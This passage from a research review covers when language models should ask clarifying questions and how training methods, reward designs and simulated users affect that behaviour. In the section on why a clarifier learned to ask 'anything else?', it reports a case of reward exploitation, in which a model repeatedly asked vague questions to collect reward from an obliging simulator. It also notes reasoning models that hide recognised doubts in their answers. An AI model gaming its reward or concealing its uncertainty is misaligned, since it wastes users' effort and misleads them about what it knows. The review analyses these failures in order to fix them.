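The rule is cruder than the theory, though. It ignores how likely each reading is, so a model following it would ask even if 99% of users meant the same film. The rule can also lead a model to answer when asking would be better. Suppose a model recognizes both films but can name the voice actor in only one, and users are equally likely to mean either. A right answer is worth 10, a wrong one −10 and "I don't know" 0. Answering at once is worth 0 on average. Asking first is worth 5 on average, minus the burden of the question, because the model can then say "I don't know" if the user means the other film. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves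 out readings that a model recognizes but cannot answer.

### When answering first is right

A low ask rate is acceptable if wrong answers are easy to correct. Suppose a model's guess has a 70% chance of matching what the user meant, and that answering a question and correcting a wrong guess each take the user one unit of effort. Guessing is then better than asking, because it takes 0.3 units on average, while asking always takes one.

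This assumes that the user notices the mistake. If she misses a fraction u of wrong answers, and each one she misses does harm worth 10, the average burden of guessing is

0.3 × ((1 − u) × 1 + u × 10) = 0.3 + 2.7u.

If she would miss more than about 26% of wrong answers, the model should then ask. If a missed mistake does harm worth 100, the threshold falls to about 2%. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of this second case, in which an owner asks how much medicine to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. A model that assumes a weight could cause harm before anyone notices.

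The simulated user in Dutta and colleagues' study never knowingly accepts a wrong reading, which is the case most favorable to guessing. GPT-5.4 finished in less than half as many turns when it answered first, and its final accuracy was at least as high. Answering first may well be the better policy for a trivia question from an attentive user, but a user who does not know that there are three films called *Annie* cannot correct the model in the same way.

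A model can also cover several readings in one reply, for example by naming the actress in each film. The user can read this in a few seconds, and the model doesn't need to ask a clarifying question. This would not work for a long report or a request with dozens of readings. Su and Cardie would count such a reply as a plain answer, so their low ask rates may partly reflect good responses. Dutta and colleagues treat it as a series of separate assumptions, and Luo and colleagues' benchmark forces a choice between answering and asking.

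Dutta and colleagues measured part of the burden, in turns and in the three kinds of error. Su and Cardie, Luo and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues did not measure it, so their results can show that a model failed to ask about an ambiguous request, but not that asking would have left the user better off.

### What ordinary training does to asking

An older study, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), tested a version of Laidlaw and colleagues' claim that training on human preferences discourages clarifying questions. The researchers took conversations in which one person was teaching, persuading or emotionally supporting another, and had models write the teacher's, persuader's or supporter's next message at each point. In the emotional support conversations, human helpers asked a clarifying question in about 3% of their messages and GPT-3.5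 never did. In the lessons, teachers asked one in 3.8% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 0.6%.

To look for a cause, the researchers trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and tested it at ten points in each. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, had no clear effect on how well the model agreed with people about when to clarify. The second stage, direct preference optimization, makes preferred replies more probable and rejected ones less so. The model agreed with people less as this stage went on (a correlation of −0.78).

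One possible reason is the preference data, in which 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question of some kind, compared with 18.4% of rejected replies. Training on such pairs pushes a model slightly away from asking questions, whether or not they would be useful.

This evidence shows when the model asked, not how often. In the emotional support conversations, the model asked clarifying questions in 0.9% of messages after preference training and 0.5% before it, a difference well within the margin of error. The preferences were also synthetic. Shaikh and colleagues found a similar loss of agreement in Llama 7B models trained on real human feedback, but that result combines clarifying questions with follow-up questions and acknowledgments. When they instructed GPT-3.5 to clarify where necessary, it asked more, but its questions matched the human helpers' timing no better than chance.

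Reasoning training appears to do more damage. It teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, often with rewards for answers that a program can check. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average than a clarifying question. The reward also doesn't penalize misleading the user, and the model has no next turn in which to use the user's reply.

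Kirichenko and colleagues measured how reasoning training affects abstention, meaning any response that avoids a definite answer to a question that does not have one. This is broader than asking for clarification, since it also includes caveats, partial answers and "I don't know". Their benchmark contains over 35,000 questions without definite answers, drawn from 20 datasets. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built on. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects in which developers train these models to reason.

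The researchers also followed Tülu 3, an open series of models with a published version for each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly increased abstention, and training on checkable answers then reduced it. The initial increase does not contradict Shaikh and colleagues, because preference training could teach a model to admit ignorance without teaching it to ask. However, when a question lacked a detail needed to answer it, as with the dog's weight, abstention fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few examples of this kind.

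When the researchers let one of the reasoning models, s1.1, produce up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512, it answered more questions correctly but abstained no more often, and in some cases less. Its reasoning often included doubts that were not reflected in its final answer, and sometimes it made up the missing detail before answering. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can register internally that a problem is unsolvable and still not indicate this in their answers.

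The reasoning models in AbstentionBench are now old, but a newer study, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. It compared seven reasoning models with versions trained only to follow instructions, and attributed the reasoning models' weaker abstention to their reasoning training. The models reasoned for at least as long about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones.

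Kirichenko and colleagues reversed part of the loss without retraining. They added a system prompt that described when not to answer, and both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, with little increase in needless abstention. The models had therefore kept at least some of their ability to hold back through training, even though they did not use it by default.

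## Training language models to ask

Ordinary training does little to make language models ask questions, and some of it teaches them to guess, so several groups have tried to train models specifically to ask. Laidlaw and colleagues end their Minecraft paper by outlining how an assistance game could do this. Other researchers have since trained models in simulated conversations, with setups that match parts of this outline. One of these experiments tests whether a model asks less when questions are penalized more heavily.

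### A conversation as an assistance game

In the outline, the players' actions are chat messages. The user and the assistant take turns until the user ends the conversation, and the state of the game is everything they have written so far. The hidden goal is a written description of a task, drawn from a large collection of tasks people might want done. A language model plays the user and is given this description. It may first get extra training on real chats. When the conversation ends, another language model compares it with the description and judges whether the assistant completed the task. Both players receive that judgment as their reward.

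Laidlaw and colleagues expect a reward for the whole conversation to encourage clarifying questions, especially when a task is too complex to describe in a message or two. They also expect less deception, because the judge checks the result against the description, so an assistant gains nothing by convincing the simulated user that a broken program works. If the goal is a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user, a coding assistant also has a reason to look for bugs the user would never notice.

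The formal game penalizes questions through its discount factor, although the outline does not mention this penalty. If each question and its answer together take one step, and the discount factor is 0.95, a finished task worth 10 is worth 9.5 after one question and about 9 after two. Without discounting, the assistant has no reason to stop asking while another question might still help.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) comes close to this design. Its assistant, the small open model Qwen3-8B, receives a request with some details hidden, can question a simulated user, and then writes a full description of what the user wants. A judge sees only that description and checks whether it states or clearly implies each hidden detail. Training compares each attempt with others at the same request, so the assistant gets no special credit for details it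 would usually guess anyway. One version of the assistant trains with patient simulated users and another with impatient ones.

### What the early methods rewarded

In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) hid the user's persona from the assistant instead of the task. The assistant might see that a user wants a pasta recipe, but not that she is vegetarian. GPT-4, which could see the persona, wrote an ideal answer for each of 25,500 combinations of persona and task. The assistant, Mistral 7B, then held ten simulated conversations for each training combination, asking up to three questions in each. The researchers kept the conversation after which the original model gave the ideal answer the highest probability, and trained the assistant on it. After two rounds, they tested the trained model on new tasks and personas, and its answers were preferred to the original model's on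 72% of tasks.

This method taught the assistant what to ask but not whether to ask, because the researchers fixed the number of questions in each conversation in advance and did not penalize asking. Training a model only to ask good questions might make it worse at answering, so they also included its own final answers in the training data. When they left those out, the model's answers got worse.

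As a control, Andukuri and colleagues replaced each conversation with one in which the simulated user had a different persona. The probability of the ideal answer still rose over the rounds of training, but stayed much lower than with the right persona. Some of the improvement therefore came from learning things useful for many users, and the rest from learning about the particular user.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, let the assistant choose between asking and answering. They suspected, like Laidlaw and colleagues, that models guess because people rate one reply at a time and never see what a clarifying question leads to. They therefore simulated the next two turns before deciding which reply was better:

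1. They took a question with several annotated answers and created one simulated user for each answer.
2. They scored a direct answer by the share of these users who wanted that answer.
3. They scored a clarifying question by the share of users who got the answer they wanted after replying to it.
4. They trained the model to prefer the reply with the higher score, with ties going to the direct answer.

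For the question about who played Annie, naming the actress in one of the three films satisfies one simulated user in three. If the model asks which film and then names the right actress for two of them, it satisfies two in three, so asking scores higher. When a question has only one reading, asking and answering usually score the same, and the tie rule favors answering. In effect, this rule sets the penalty for asking just above zero. The model should ask whenever doing so improves accuracy at all, so it cannot learn that some questions help too little to be worth the user's time.

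The researchers trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Simulating the later turns improved F1 by 4% to 5% compared with training on ratings of single replies. F1 combines the share of wanted answers that the system gives with the share of its answers that are wanted. A version trained to decide when to ask was about 3% more accurate in that decision than existing methods. The gains are modest, but they come from changing what the preference labels measure, which supports the claim that rating single replies discourages useful questions.

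### An assistant that pays for its questions

In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) penalized the assistant for each question and told it the size of the penalty. This is the closest test so far of the theory's prediction that an assistant should ask less as the burden of asking grows.

One language model plays a user who knows which reading of a question she means, and another plays the assistant. The assistant can guess, list answers for several readings, or ask one clarifying question and then do either. Its reward is

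accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the final answer,

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The price of a question, α, is 0, 2 or 20, and the price of a word, β, is 0.1, 0.7 or 5. The assistant sees both prices in its prompt. Leaving aside any change in the length of the answer, it should ask when the question would raise its expected accuracy by more than α, which is the value-of-information rule in different units.

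One test question asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. Suppose both readings are equally likely and the assistant knows both answers. Asking then raises its expected accuracy from 50 to 100, so it should ask whenever the penalty for asking is below 50. If it knows only one of the answers, asking helps much less. This limited how much Gemma 2 9B, the model in the main experiments, gained from asking. When the researchers forced the untrained model to ask before answering ambiguous AmbigQA questions, its average accuracy rose only from 14 to 16. On PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents that the assistant can read, it rose from 52 to 63. With a penalty of 20, then, the penalty usually outweighs the gain in accuracy on both sets.

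Berant and colleagues trained the model on its own best conversations. The conversation with the highest reward may just be a lucky one, because a guess that happens to be right earns full accuracy and avoids the penalty for asking a clarifying question. They therefore sampled 192 conversations for each question and grouped them by penalty settings and by the assistant's sequence of actions, such as asking and then answering. They found the sequence with the highest average reward across all interpretations of the question, and trained the model on the best conversation that followed it. In a test with one round of training instead of the full method's three, skipping this grouping lowered the average reward on ambiguous AmbigQA questions from about 2 to −12.

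The table shows the share of conversations in which each assistant asked a question. The prompted models received the same description of the reward but no training on it.

| Assistant | Questions | Ask rate at α = 0 | At α = 2 | At α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | AmbigQA | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | AmbigQA | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | AmbigQA | 34% | 30% | 22% |
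| Gemma 2 2B, trained | PACIFIC | 35% | 29% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, prompted | PACIFIC | 20% | 18% | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained | PACIFIC | 6% | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | PACIFIC | 3% | 3% | 4% |

All three trained models asked less as the penalty for asking rose. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked twice as often when the penalty was high as when there was none, so understanding the instructions was evidently not enough. Gemini 3 Flash asked less as the penalty rose, even without training, so this may become easier as models improve. At penalties the trained Gemma 2 9B had not seen, its ask rates fell between those for the nearest training penalties. This shows that it had learned more than a separate ask rate for each of the three training penalties, at least within the range it had trained on.

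The trained model also asked more often when a question was ambiguous. Averaged over all the penalties for asking, it asked about 40% of the time on ambiguous AmbigQA questions and 26% on clear ones. Before training, the prompted model asked about two-thirds of the time on both. On PACIFIC, the trained model asked in 43% of ambiguous cases and 21% of clear ones.

Choosing when to ask was harder for the model. The researchers worked out whether it should ask about each test question under penalties of 0 and 20 for asking, then checked whether it switched between asking and not asking when it should. On AmbigQA, it made the correct switch in 45% of the cases that called for one, and only 49% of the switches it made were correct. On PACIFIC, the figures were 62% and 58%. The model seems to have lowered its ask rate by dropping some useful questions along with useless ones.

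The model asked only 55% of the time when asking carried no penalty, possibly because asking could still lower its accuracy. In theory, an assistant can ignore any answer that doesn't help, but in practice the extra information can confuse a language model. Forcing the untrained model to ask about clear AmbigQA questions lowered its accuracy from 36 to 32. The model could also list several answers, which sometimes made a question unnecessary.

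Real users do not give a number for how much an interruption bothers them, and Berant and colleagues leave estimating it from a user's preferences or feedback to later work. They also did not vary how reliable the user's answers were, so the experiment tests the prediction about the burden of asking but not the one about the quality of the answers.

For some purposes, a developer can train a model to ask without using a reward. In *A Small Model Asks Better*, He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026) fine-tuned small models on 3,509 requests labeled as ambiguous or clear. Many of the clear requests only looked ambiguous, such as a question about "this division" from a user who had already named her division. The best result was 96.6% accuracy on 383 test requests, compared with 73% for labeling every request clear. They found that larger models without this training tended to ask too much or too little.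 But each label gives the same right answer for every user, so a model trained this way can't learn to ask a user at her desk but make its best guess for one who is driving.

### Rewarding what an answer reveals

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model to ask questions during customer-service tasks. They used τ-bench, an environment in which a simulated customer has detailed instructions and an agent uses software tools to look up and change orders or bookings. They added a second, much smaller model, the clarifier, and trained only that model. After each of the agent's tool calls, the clarifier reads the conversation and decides whether to ask the customer a question.

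The reward for a question is

log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation),

with both terms divided by the number of tokens, or word pieces, in the written goal. The clarifier itself supplies the probabilities. It reads the true goal one token at a time, and the reward calculation records how probable it found each token, with and without the customer's answer.

Suppose the only unknown is how the customer wants to pay, and four methods are equally likely. If we ignore the division by length, the true method starts with a log-probability of ln(1/4) = −1.39.

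- If the clarifier asks which method she wants and she names it, the log-probability rises to 0 and the reward is 1.39.
- If it asks a question that rules out two methods, the log-probability rises to ln(1/2) = −0.69 and the reward is 0.69.
- If it asks whether she still wants to go ahead, the four methods remain equally likely and the reward is 0.

In a real example from Deng and colleagues, a customer wants to exchange black synthetic sneakers in size 6 for gray leather ones in size 10, using a particular gift card. Asking her to confirm the exchange lowered the average log-probability of the goal's tokens from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. Asking how she wanted to pay revealed the gift card number and raised the average to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65. This second change took the typical probability of each token from 3.8% to 7.3%. Staying silent always earns exactly 0, so a question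 that only adds text can be slightly worse than no question.

This reward credits the clarifier for information whether or not the agent needs it, whereas an assistance game values an answer only if it leads to better actions. Averaging over tokens also favors details that take many unpredictable tokens to write. A gift card number can raise the average more than the shoe color "gray", even though getting either wrong would spoil the order.

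The reward does at least require the clarifier to move toward the true goal. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, measure information gain without using a hidden goal. They have several language models answer the same request, group the answers by meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups, which is high when the models disagree. A question's information gain is the amount by which a simulated reply reduces that disagreement. If ten models split eight to two, the entropy is 0.50 (using natural logarithms), above the method's threshold of 0.45 for asking. A nine-to-one split gives 0.33, which is below the threshold. Other models then review the case before Yang and colleagues use it for training. The method is practical when nobody knows the true goal, but the models may all agree on the same wrong reading, which leaves no measured disagreement to reduce.

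### From retail tasks to airline tasks

Deng and colleagues trained a clarifier based on Qwen3-1.7B using 500 recorded retail tasks. They tested it on 115 new retail tasks and on 50 airline tasks, which involve different tools and kinds of request. The agent was Qwen3-8B, and the scores are averages over three runs.

For comparison, they also trained a clarifier whose reward came from a language model that ranked the candidate questions by quality and relevance. Models are often trained this way when no program can check their output. Another version was rewarded for a high probability of the goal after the answer, without subtracting the probability before it.

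| Clarifier | Retail success | Airline success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained with the judge's ratings | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the final probability only | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |
| None, but the customer gives all details at the start | 20% | 16% | 0 |

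The judge's ratings worked as well as information gain on retail tasks but hurt results on airline tasks. One plausible reason is that the judge rewarded questions that sounded helpful, while the information-gain reward depended on what the customer's answer contributed. Subtracting the earlier probability also keeps the reward from crediting a question for things the clarifier already knew.

These differences amount to very few tasks, however. The improvement from 16.5% to 18.3% on retail is two tasks out of 115. On airline tasks, the rise from 14.3% to 17.3% is an average of one and a half tasks out of 50, and the judge-trained clarifier's fall to 8.0% is about three. Even the gap between the two trained clarifiers is fewer than five airline tasks. With 50 tasks and a success rate near 15%, the standard error of a single score is about five percentage points. Running the same tasks three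 times averages out some of the randomness in the conversations, but it doesn't show how the clarifier would do on different tasks.

In the last row of the table, where the customer explained everything at the start, the agent still failed at least 80% of the tasks. Missing information was not its main problem, so even a perfect clarifier could not have helped much. On airline tasks, Deng and colleagues' clarifier beat the full explanation by less than one task. They suggest that the agent copes better with details that arrive gradually. That may be true, but such a small difference is weak evidence for it.

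Tests with other agents give somewhat better evidence. The researchers paired the clarifier with five different agents, and all five succeeded more often in both domains, by an average of 1.4 points on retail tasks and 5.4 on airline tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most, rising from 30% to 42% on airline tasks. But an untrained Qwen3-8B clarifier raised the same agent to 40%, so most of that gain did not depend on the new reward. The five results are also not fully independent, because all the agents were tested on the same 165 tasks.

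The number of questions changed more clearly, from 4.2 per task for the untrained clarifier to 1.3 for the trained one, with no loss of success. The clarifier learned to ask less even though the reward included no explicit penalty for questions, probably because useless questions tended to score lower than asking nothing.

The clarifier could still ask too late, because it gets a turn only after the agent has used a tool. In one case, a customer requested a cabin upgrade for up to $600 without saying whether the limit applied to the upgrade or to the total. The agent made the upgrade, and then the clarifier asked about the budget. The customer's answer happened to fit the upgrade, but if it hadn't, the question would have come too late to prevent the mistake. Assistance games predict that an agent will ask before taking an action that is hard to reverse.

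### Why the model learned to ask "anything else?"

In early trials, Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier with τ-bench's standard simulated customer, which is instructed to reveal information gradually. Even a vague question, such as whether it had anything to add, prompted this customer to disclose the next part of its goal, and the reward counted each disclosure as information gain. The clarifier soon learned to ask vague questions repeatedly, which did not work in more complex situations that required a precise question.

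The researchers responded by training with a stricter customer, who replies to a vague question with "No, that's all" or asks the clarifier to be more specific, and discloses a detail only when the question is relevant to it. They tested with the standard customer.

An assistance game with a penalty for questions would have discouraged the repetition. Suppose the customer has six undisclosed details, but the agent needs only the payment method to finish the task. Finishing the task adds 10 to the score, and each question subtracts 1. In response to vague questions, the customer reveals the details in a fixed order, with the payment method fourth.

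| Strategy | Reward in the assistance game | Details that earn information-gain reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask how she wants to pay | 10 − 1 = 9 | 1 |
| Ask "anything else?" until she mentions payment | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 |
| Ask "anything else?" until she has no more to add | 10 − 6 = 4 | 6 |

The assistance game ranks the strategies in the reverse order because it rewards the finished task once and subtracts a penalty for each question. The information-gain reward scores each question separately, so the clarifier is rewarded for every detail it draws out, whether or not the task needs it. Without the penalty for questions, all three strategies would score 10, and an assistance game would give the model no reason to prefer the direct question.

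A penalty for asking would not fix every case. If the customer always mentioned payment first, a single "anything else?" would earn 9 in an assistance game, the same as the precise question. A model that learned to ask the vague question would do well with this simulated customer but might do badly with people. Preventing this requires a better human model, which the stricter customer was meant to provide.

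A simulated user can also be too hard to question. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) tested this by putting 50 people in the assistant's role. Each questioned a simulated shopper for up to 15 turns, then ranked 15 products by how well they matched what she wanted. They put the right product first in 24 of the 50 sessions, while random guessing would do so in about three. They succeeded 67% of the time when the shopper wanted an antacid but only 18% when she wanted a travel mug. A trained model that does badly with such a shopper may have asked poor questions, or she may have revealed too little for anyone to work out what she wanted.

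## Whether habits learned from simulated users carry over to people

Language models that learn to ask clarifying questions are mostly trained with simulated users. In assistance-game terms, the simulator is the human model, and training produces a best response to the simulator's behavior. The Minecraft assistants also depended heavily on the human model they trained with. The main test of a conversational assistant's learned behavior is therefore whether it continues when people replace the simulator.

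A small difference between simulated and real users can reverse the best policy, as an invented example shows. Suppose finishing a task as the user wants is worth 10, and an assistant that guesses succeeds 60% of the time, so guessing is worth 6 on average. Three questions would settle every detail. With a simulated user who always answers, asking is worth 10. If a real user gives up with probability 0.2 at each question, she answers all three only 51% of the time, so asking is worth 5.1 and guessing is better. An assistant trained with the simulator cannot learn this. It may also learn to exploit the simulator, like the clarifier that kept asking an obliging customer whether there was anything else.

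### CollabLLM and its user study

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to help a simulated user with documents, code and mathematics, then tested it with 201 people. GPT-4o-mini played the simulated user. It had access to the goal, such as a finished article, and instructions to start with vague requests and supply details when the assistant asked for them.

The researchers scored each reply by what it led to:

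1. The assistant writes a reply.
2. The simulator and the assistant continue the conversation for up to two more turns. They do this three times.
3. Each continuation earns points for success at the task and up to one point for interactivity, which another language model judges. It loses up to one point for length.
4. The average over the continuations is the reward for the reply.

For code and mathematics, the length penalty is 0.5 points per 1,000 tokens. A 50-token question therefore loses 0.025 points and a 600-token draft loses 0.3, so a question that prevents one wrong draft lowers the total penalty. But the interactivity judge also gives its top mark to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". A model trained this way may therefore ask because questions raise its interactivity score, whether or not the answers help.

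Wu and colleagues tested the assistant on Abg-CoQA, a set of ambiguous and clear questions. After training on coding conversations alone, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions and 28% of the clear ones, compared with 16% and 10% for the original model. The wider gap between the rates shows that it had become better at telling the two kinds of question apart, but it also asked needlessly almost three times as often. This is evidence that asking carried over to a new task. Because no user replies in this test, it doesn't show whether asking also carries over to conversations with people.

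In the user study, each participant wrote a document over at least eight turns with the original model, the original model with a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions, or the trained model. Wu and colleagues report that training increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model.

With the trained model, 56.9% of participants rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% with the original. The difference exactly matches the satisfaction figure, so that figure is probably a gap of 17.6 percentage points, not a 17.6% higher average rating. The published percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people. For groups of that size, the margin of error is about 18 points, so the gap is just within what chance could produce. Conversations averaged 28 minutes, so the time saved was roughly three minutes.

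The trained model also took 15.6% less time than the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. Together, the two time figures imply that prompting the original model to ask questions made conversations about 6% longer.

Wu and colleagues do not report how often any assistant asked a question in these conversations. One participant praised the trained model for "asking questions and making you think of things you never thought of", and another complained that it asked for information it already had. Participants may have preferred the trained model for its questions, suggestions or shorter replies.

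### Changing only the simulated user

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained several assistants that differed only in the simulated user each practiced with. They took the users' goals from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. About 300,000 conversations remained after they removed duplicates, stock prompts and conversations in other languages. A language model wrote a short summary of what the user wanted in each one, which they call the intent. The simulated user could see the intent, but the assistant could not.

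They compared four simulators, all based on the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- **Plain role-play:** the model acts as a user with the given intent. Its prompt, adapted from Wu and colleagues, tells it to be vague at first and let the assistant ask for details.
- **Role-play with a real opening:** the first message comes from the original conversation, and the model writes the rest.
- **Role-play with personas:** the conversation starts with a real message, and the model may also have to be impatient, type carelessly or ask side questions.
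- **Fine-tuned:** the model has learned to imitate the messages that people wrote in WildChat. Its conversations also start with a real message.

The main assistants all started as Qwen2.5-3B. Each was trained on roughly 100,000 simulated conversations of up to five exchanges. Two language models that were given the intent scored each conversation for helpfulness, and training made the higher-scoring conversations more likely.

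This resembles the assistance game that Laidlaw and colleagues outlined, but the hidden goal contains much less detail. An intent such as "rewrite a text concisely" leaves out most of what a clarifying question would ask about. If the assistant asks about tone, the simulated user has to invent a preference. The summary also comes from what the user said, so it may omit preferences she would have mentioned only if asked.

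Suh and colleagues then tested three of the assistants with 283 people. Each participant chose a writing task, answered questions about it, and worked with two unnamed assistants for at least five turns. At each turn, she saw a reply from each and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from there. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
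|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training with plain role-play brought no detectable benefit to people, but training with a simulator fine-tuned to imitate real users brought a moderate one. Part of that benefit may have come from the real opening messages, which plain role-play lacks. The researchers also tested the assistants on WildBench, which contains 1,024 real conversations and checks the assistant's final reply against a list of requirements. The assistant trained with plain role-play met 53.6% of the requirements. Starting the role-play with a real message raised this to 56.6%, and adding personas raised it to 57.7%. The assistant trained with the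 fine-tuned simulator met 61.5%. The real opening alone therefore accounts for 3.0 of the 7.9 points between plain role-play and the fine-tuned simulator. The human study did not include the assistants trained with real openings and role-play, either with or without personas.

It was also limited to writing, where the choice of simulator probably matters most. On WildBench, the assistants trained with plain role-play and with the fine-tuned simulator differed most in creative writing and did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding.

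### What an unfamiliar simulator can and cannot reveal

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. One of these was new to all the assistants. It was a second fine-tuned model, trained on later WildChat conversations with newer versions of ChatGPT. The scores below are helpfulness ratings out of 100. They can be compared across each row but not down each column, because some simulated users are easier to please.

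| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with plain role-play scored 20 points more than the untrained assistant when tested with its own training partner, but 12 points more with either fine-tuned simulator. The assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator scored 20 to 22 points more than the untrained assistant with all three partners.

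These tests correctly predicted which assistant people would prefer, but they overstated how well the role-play training would transfer. The training gave a 12-point advantage with unfamiliar simulators but no measurable advantage with people. One possible reason is that the same two judges supplied both the training reward and the test scores. Changing the simulator shows whether an assistant has adapted to one simulated user's quirks, but not whether it has adapted to what the judges reward.

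The researchers also compared the simulators' messages with what people had written at the same points in real conversations. The role-playing models almost never ended a conversation, while the fine-tuned model usually ended it where the person had. An assistant trained with role-playing models therefore has little chance to learn that a user might leave.

When Suh and colleagues replaced the role-playing model with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the resulting assistants did not improve significantly. But increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's WildBench score from 60.7% to 64.8%. A larger model can imitate real user messages more closely if it is trained on them, but if it is only told to act like a user, it may just write more fluently.

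Suh and colleagues did not measure whether the assistant asked clarifying questions in any of these tests. As they acknowledge, an assistant cannot score better on WildBench by asking, because it writes only the last reply. Asking may have hurt its ratings in the human study, because participants judged each pair of replies before they could see what a question would lead to. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this kind of comparison discourages clarifying questions. The participants' reasons that Suh and colleagues quote are about length, organization and tone.

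Their result with plain role-play seems to conflict with that of Wu and colleagues, whose assistant did better with people after training with a very similar simulated user. But the two studies used different models, and Wu and colleagues also rewarded interactivity and penalized length. Wu and colleagues' participants rated a whole conversation with one assistant, so a useful question had time to improve later replies. The conflict may also be smaller than it seems, because the earlier study had a wide margin of error.

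### A simulated user that rates each reply

In Suh and colleagues' experiments, separate judges decided how satisfied the user should be. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) builds this judgment into the simulated user. Before each new message, the simulator writes a hidden evaluation of the assistant's last reply. It contains a private thought, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the assistant followed the instructions, whether the user will criticize or praise the reply, and a few words of feedback.

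People in WildChat did not write such evaluations, so the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer about 239,000 of them from each user's next message. They trained simulators to produce both the evaluation and the message. Ratings from the smallest simulator, with four billion parameters, correlated only loosely (0.38) with those that people gave in 909 separate conversations, but this was better than the 0.24 for a role-playing model of the same size.

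Naous and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B assistants with these small simulators and tested them on WildBench.

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 28.8% |
| Role-play | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Role-play | Its own ratings | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned, no hidden evaluation | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned, with hidden evaluation | Separate judge | 41.1% |
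| Fine-tuned, with hidden evaluation | Its own ratings | 41.4% |

Training helped a great deal with every simulator, and the choice of simulator made little difference. The clearest benefit of the hidden evaluation was removing the need for a separate judge, which cut training computation by more than half. The researchers tested each trained assistant three times but do not report repeating the training, and repeating it could change the order of the last five rows.

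Suh and colleagues had found a larger effect with the same 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. Switching from role-play that began with a real message to the fine-tuned simulator raised its WildBench score by 5.1 points, compared with 0.8 points in the closest comparison from Naous and colleagues. A likely reason for the difference is that Naous and colleagues used conversations of only three exchanges. The first message was real, so the simulator wrote at most two messages, which left little room for unrealistic behavior to affect the assistant.

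Short conversations also make it harder to learn to ask. The assistant's reward was its average rating over all turns. If a user rates a clarifying question 2, because it does not do the task, and the next two replies 5, the average is 4. An assistant that makes a passable guess and earns a 4 on all three replies gets the same average. Over five turns, if later replies keep the same ratings, asking would average 4.4 and guessing 4. Suh and colleagues raise the same concern about shortening simulated conversations, although doing so would help keep a simulator realistic.

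A simulated user that rarely complains also makes guessing look safer than it is. At points where real users had criticized a reply, the small simulator with hidden evaluations did so 55% of the time and the role-playing model 42%. Naous and colleagues did not measure how often their assistants asked questions and did not test the assistants with people.

### The missing experiment

To test whether asking carries over, researchers would need to take one assistant that had learned to ask from a simulated user and measure how often it asks with that simulator, with an unfamiliar one and with people. All three would need to make both clear and underspecified requests and have definite goals that the assistant cannot see.

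If every partner, human or simulated, sends the same opening message, the assistant can't tell them apart, so it will ask equally often on the first turn, apart from random variation. Partners should therefore write their own openings in part of the experiment, to test whether the assistant still notices missing information when people phrase requests their own way. Identical openings would be useful for comparing later turns, including whether people's answers improve the result as much as the simulator's do.

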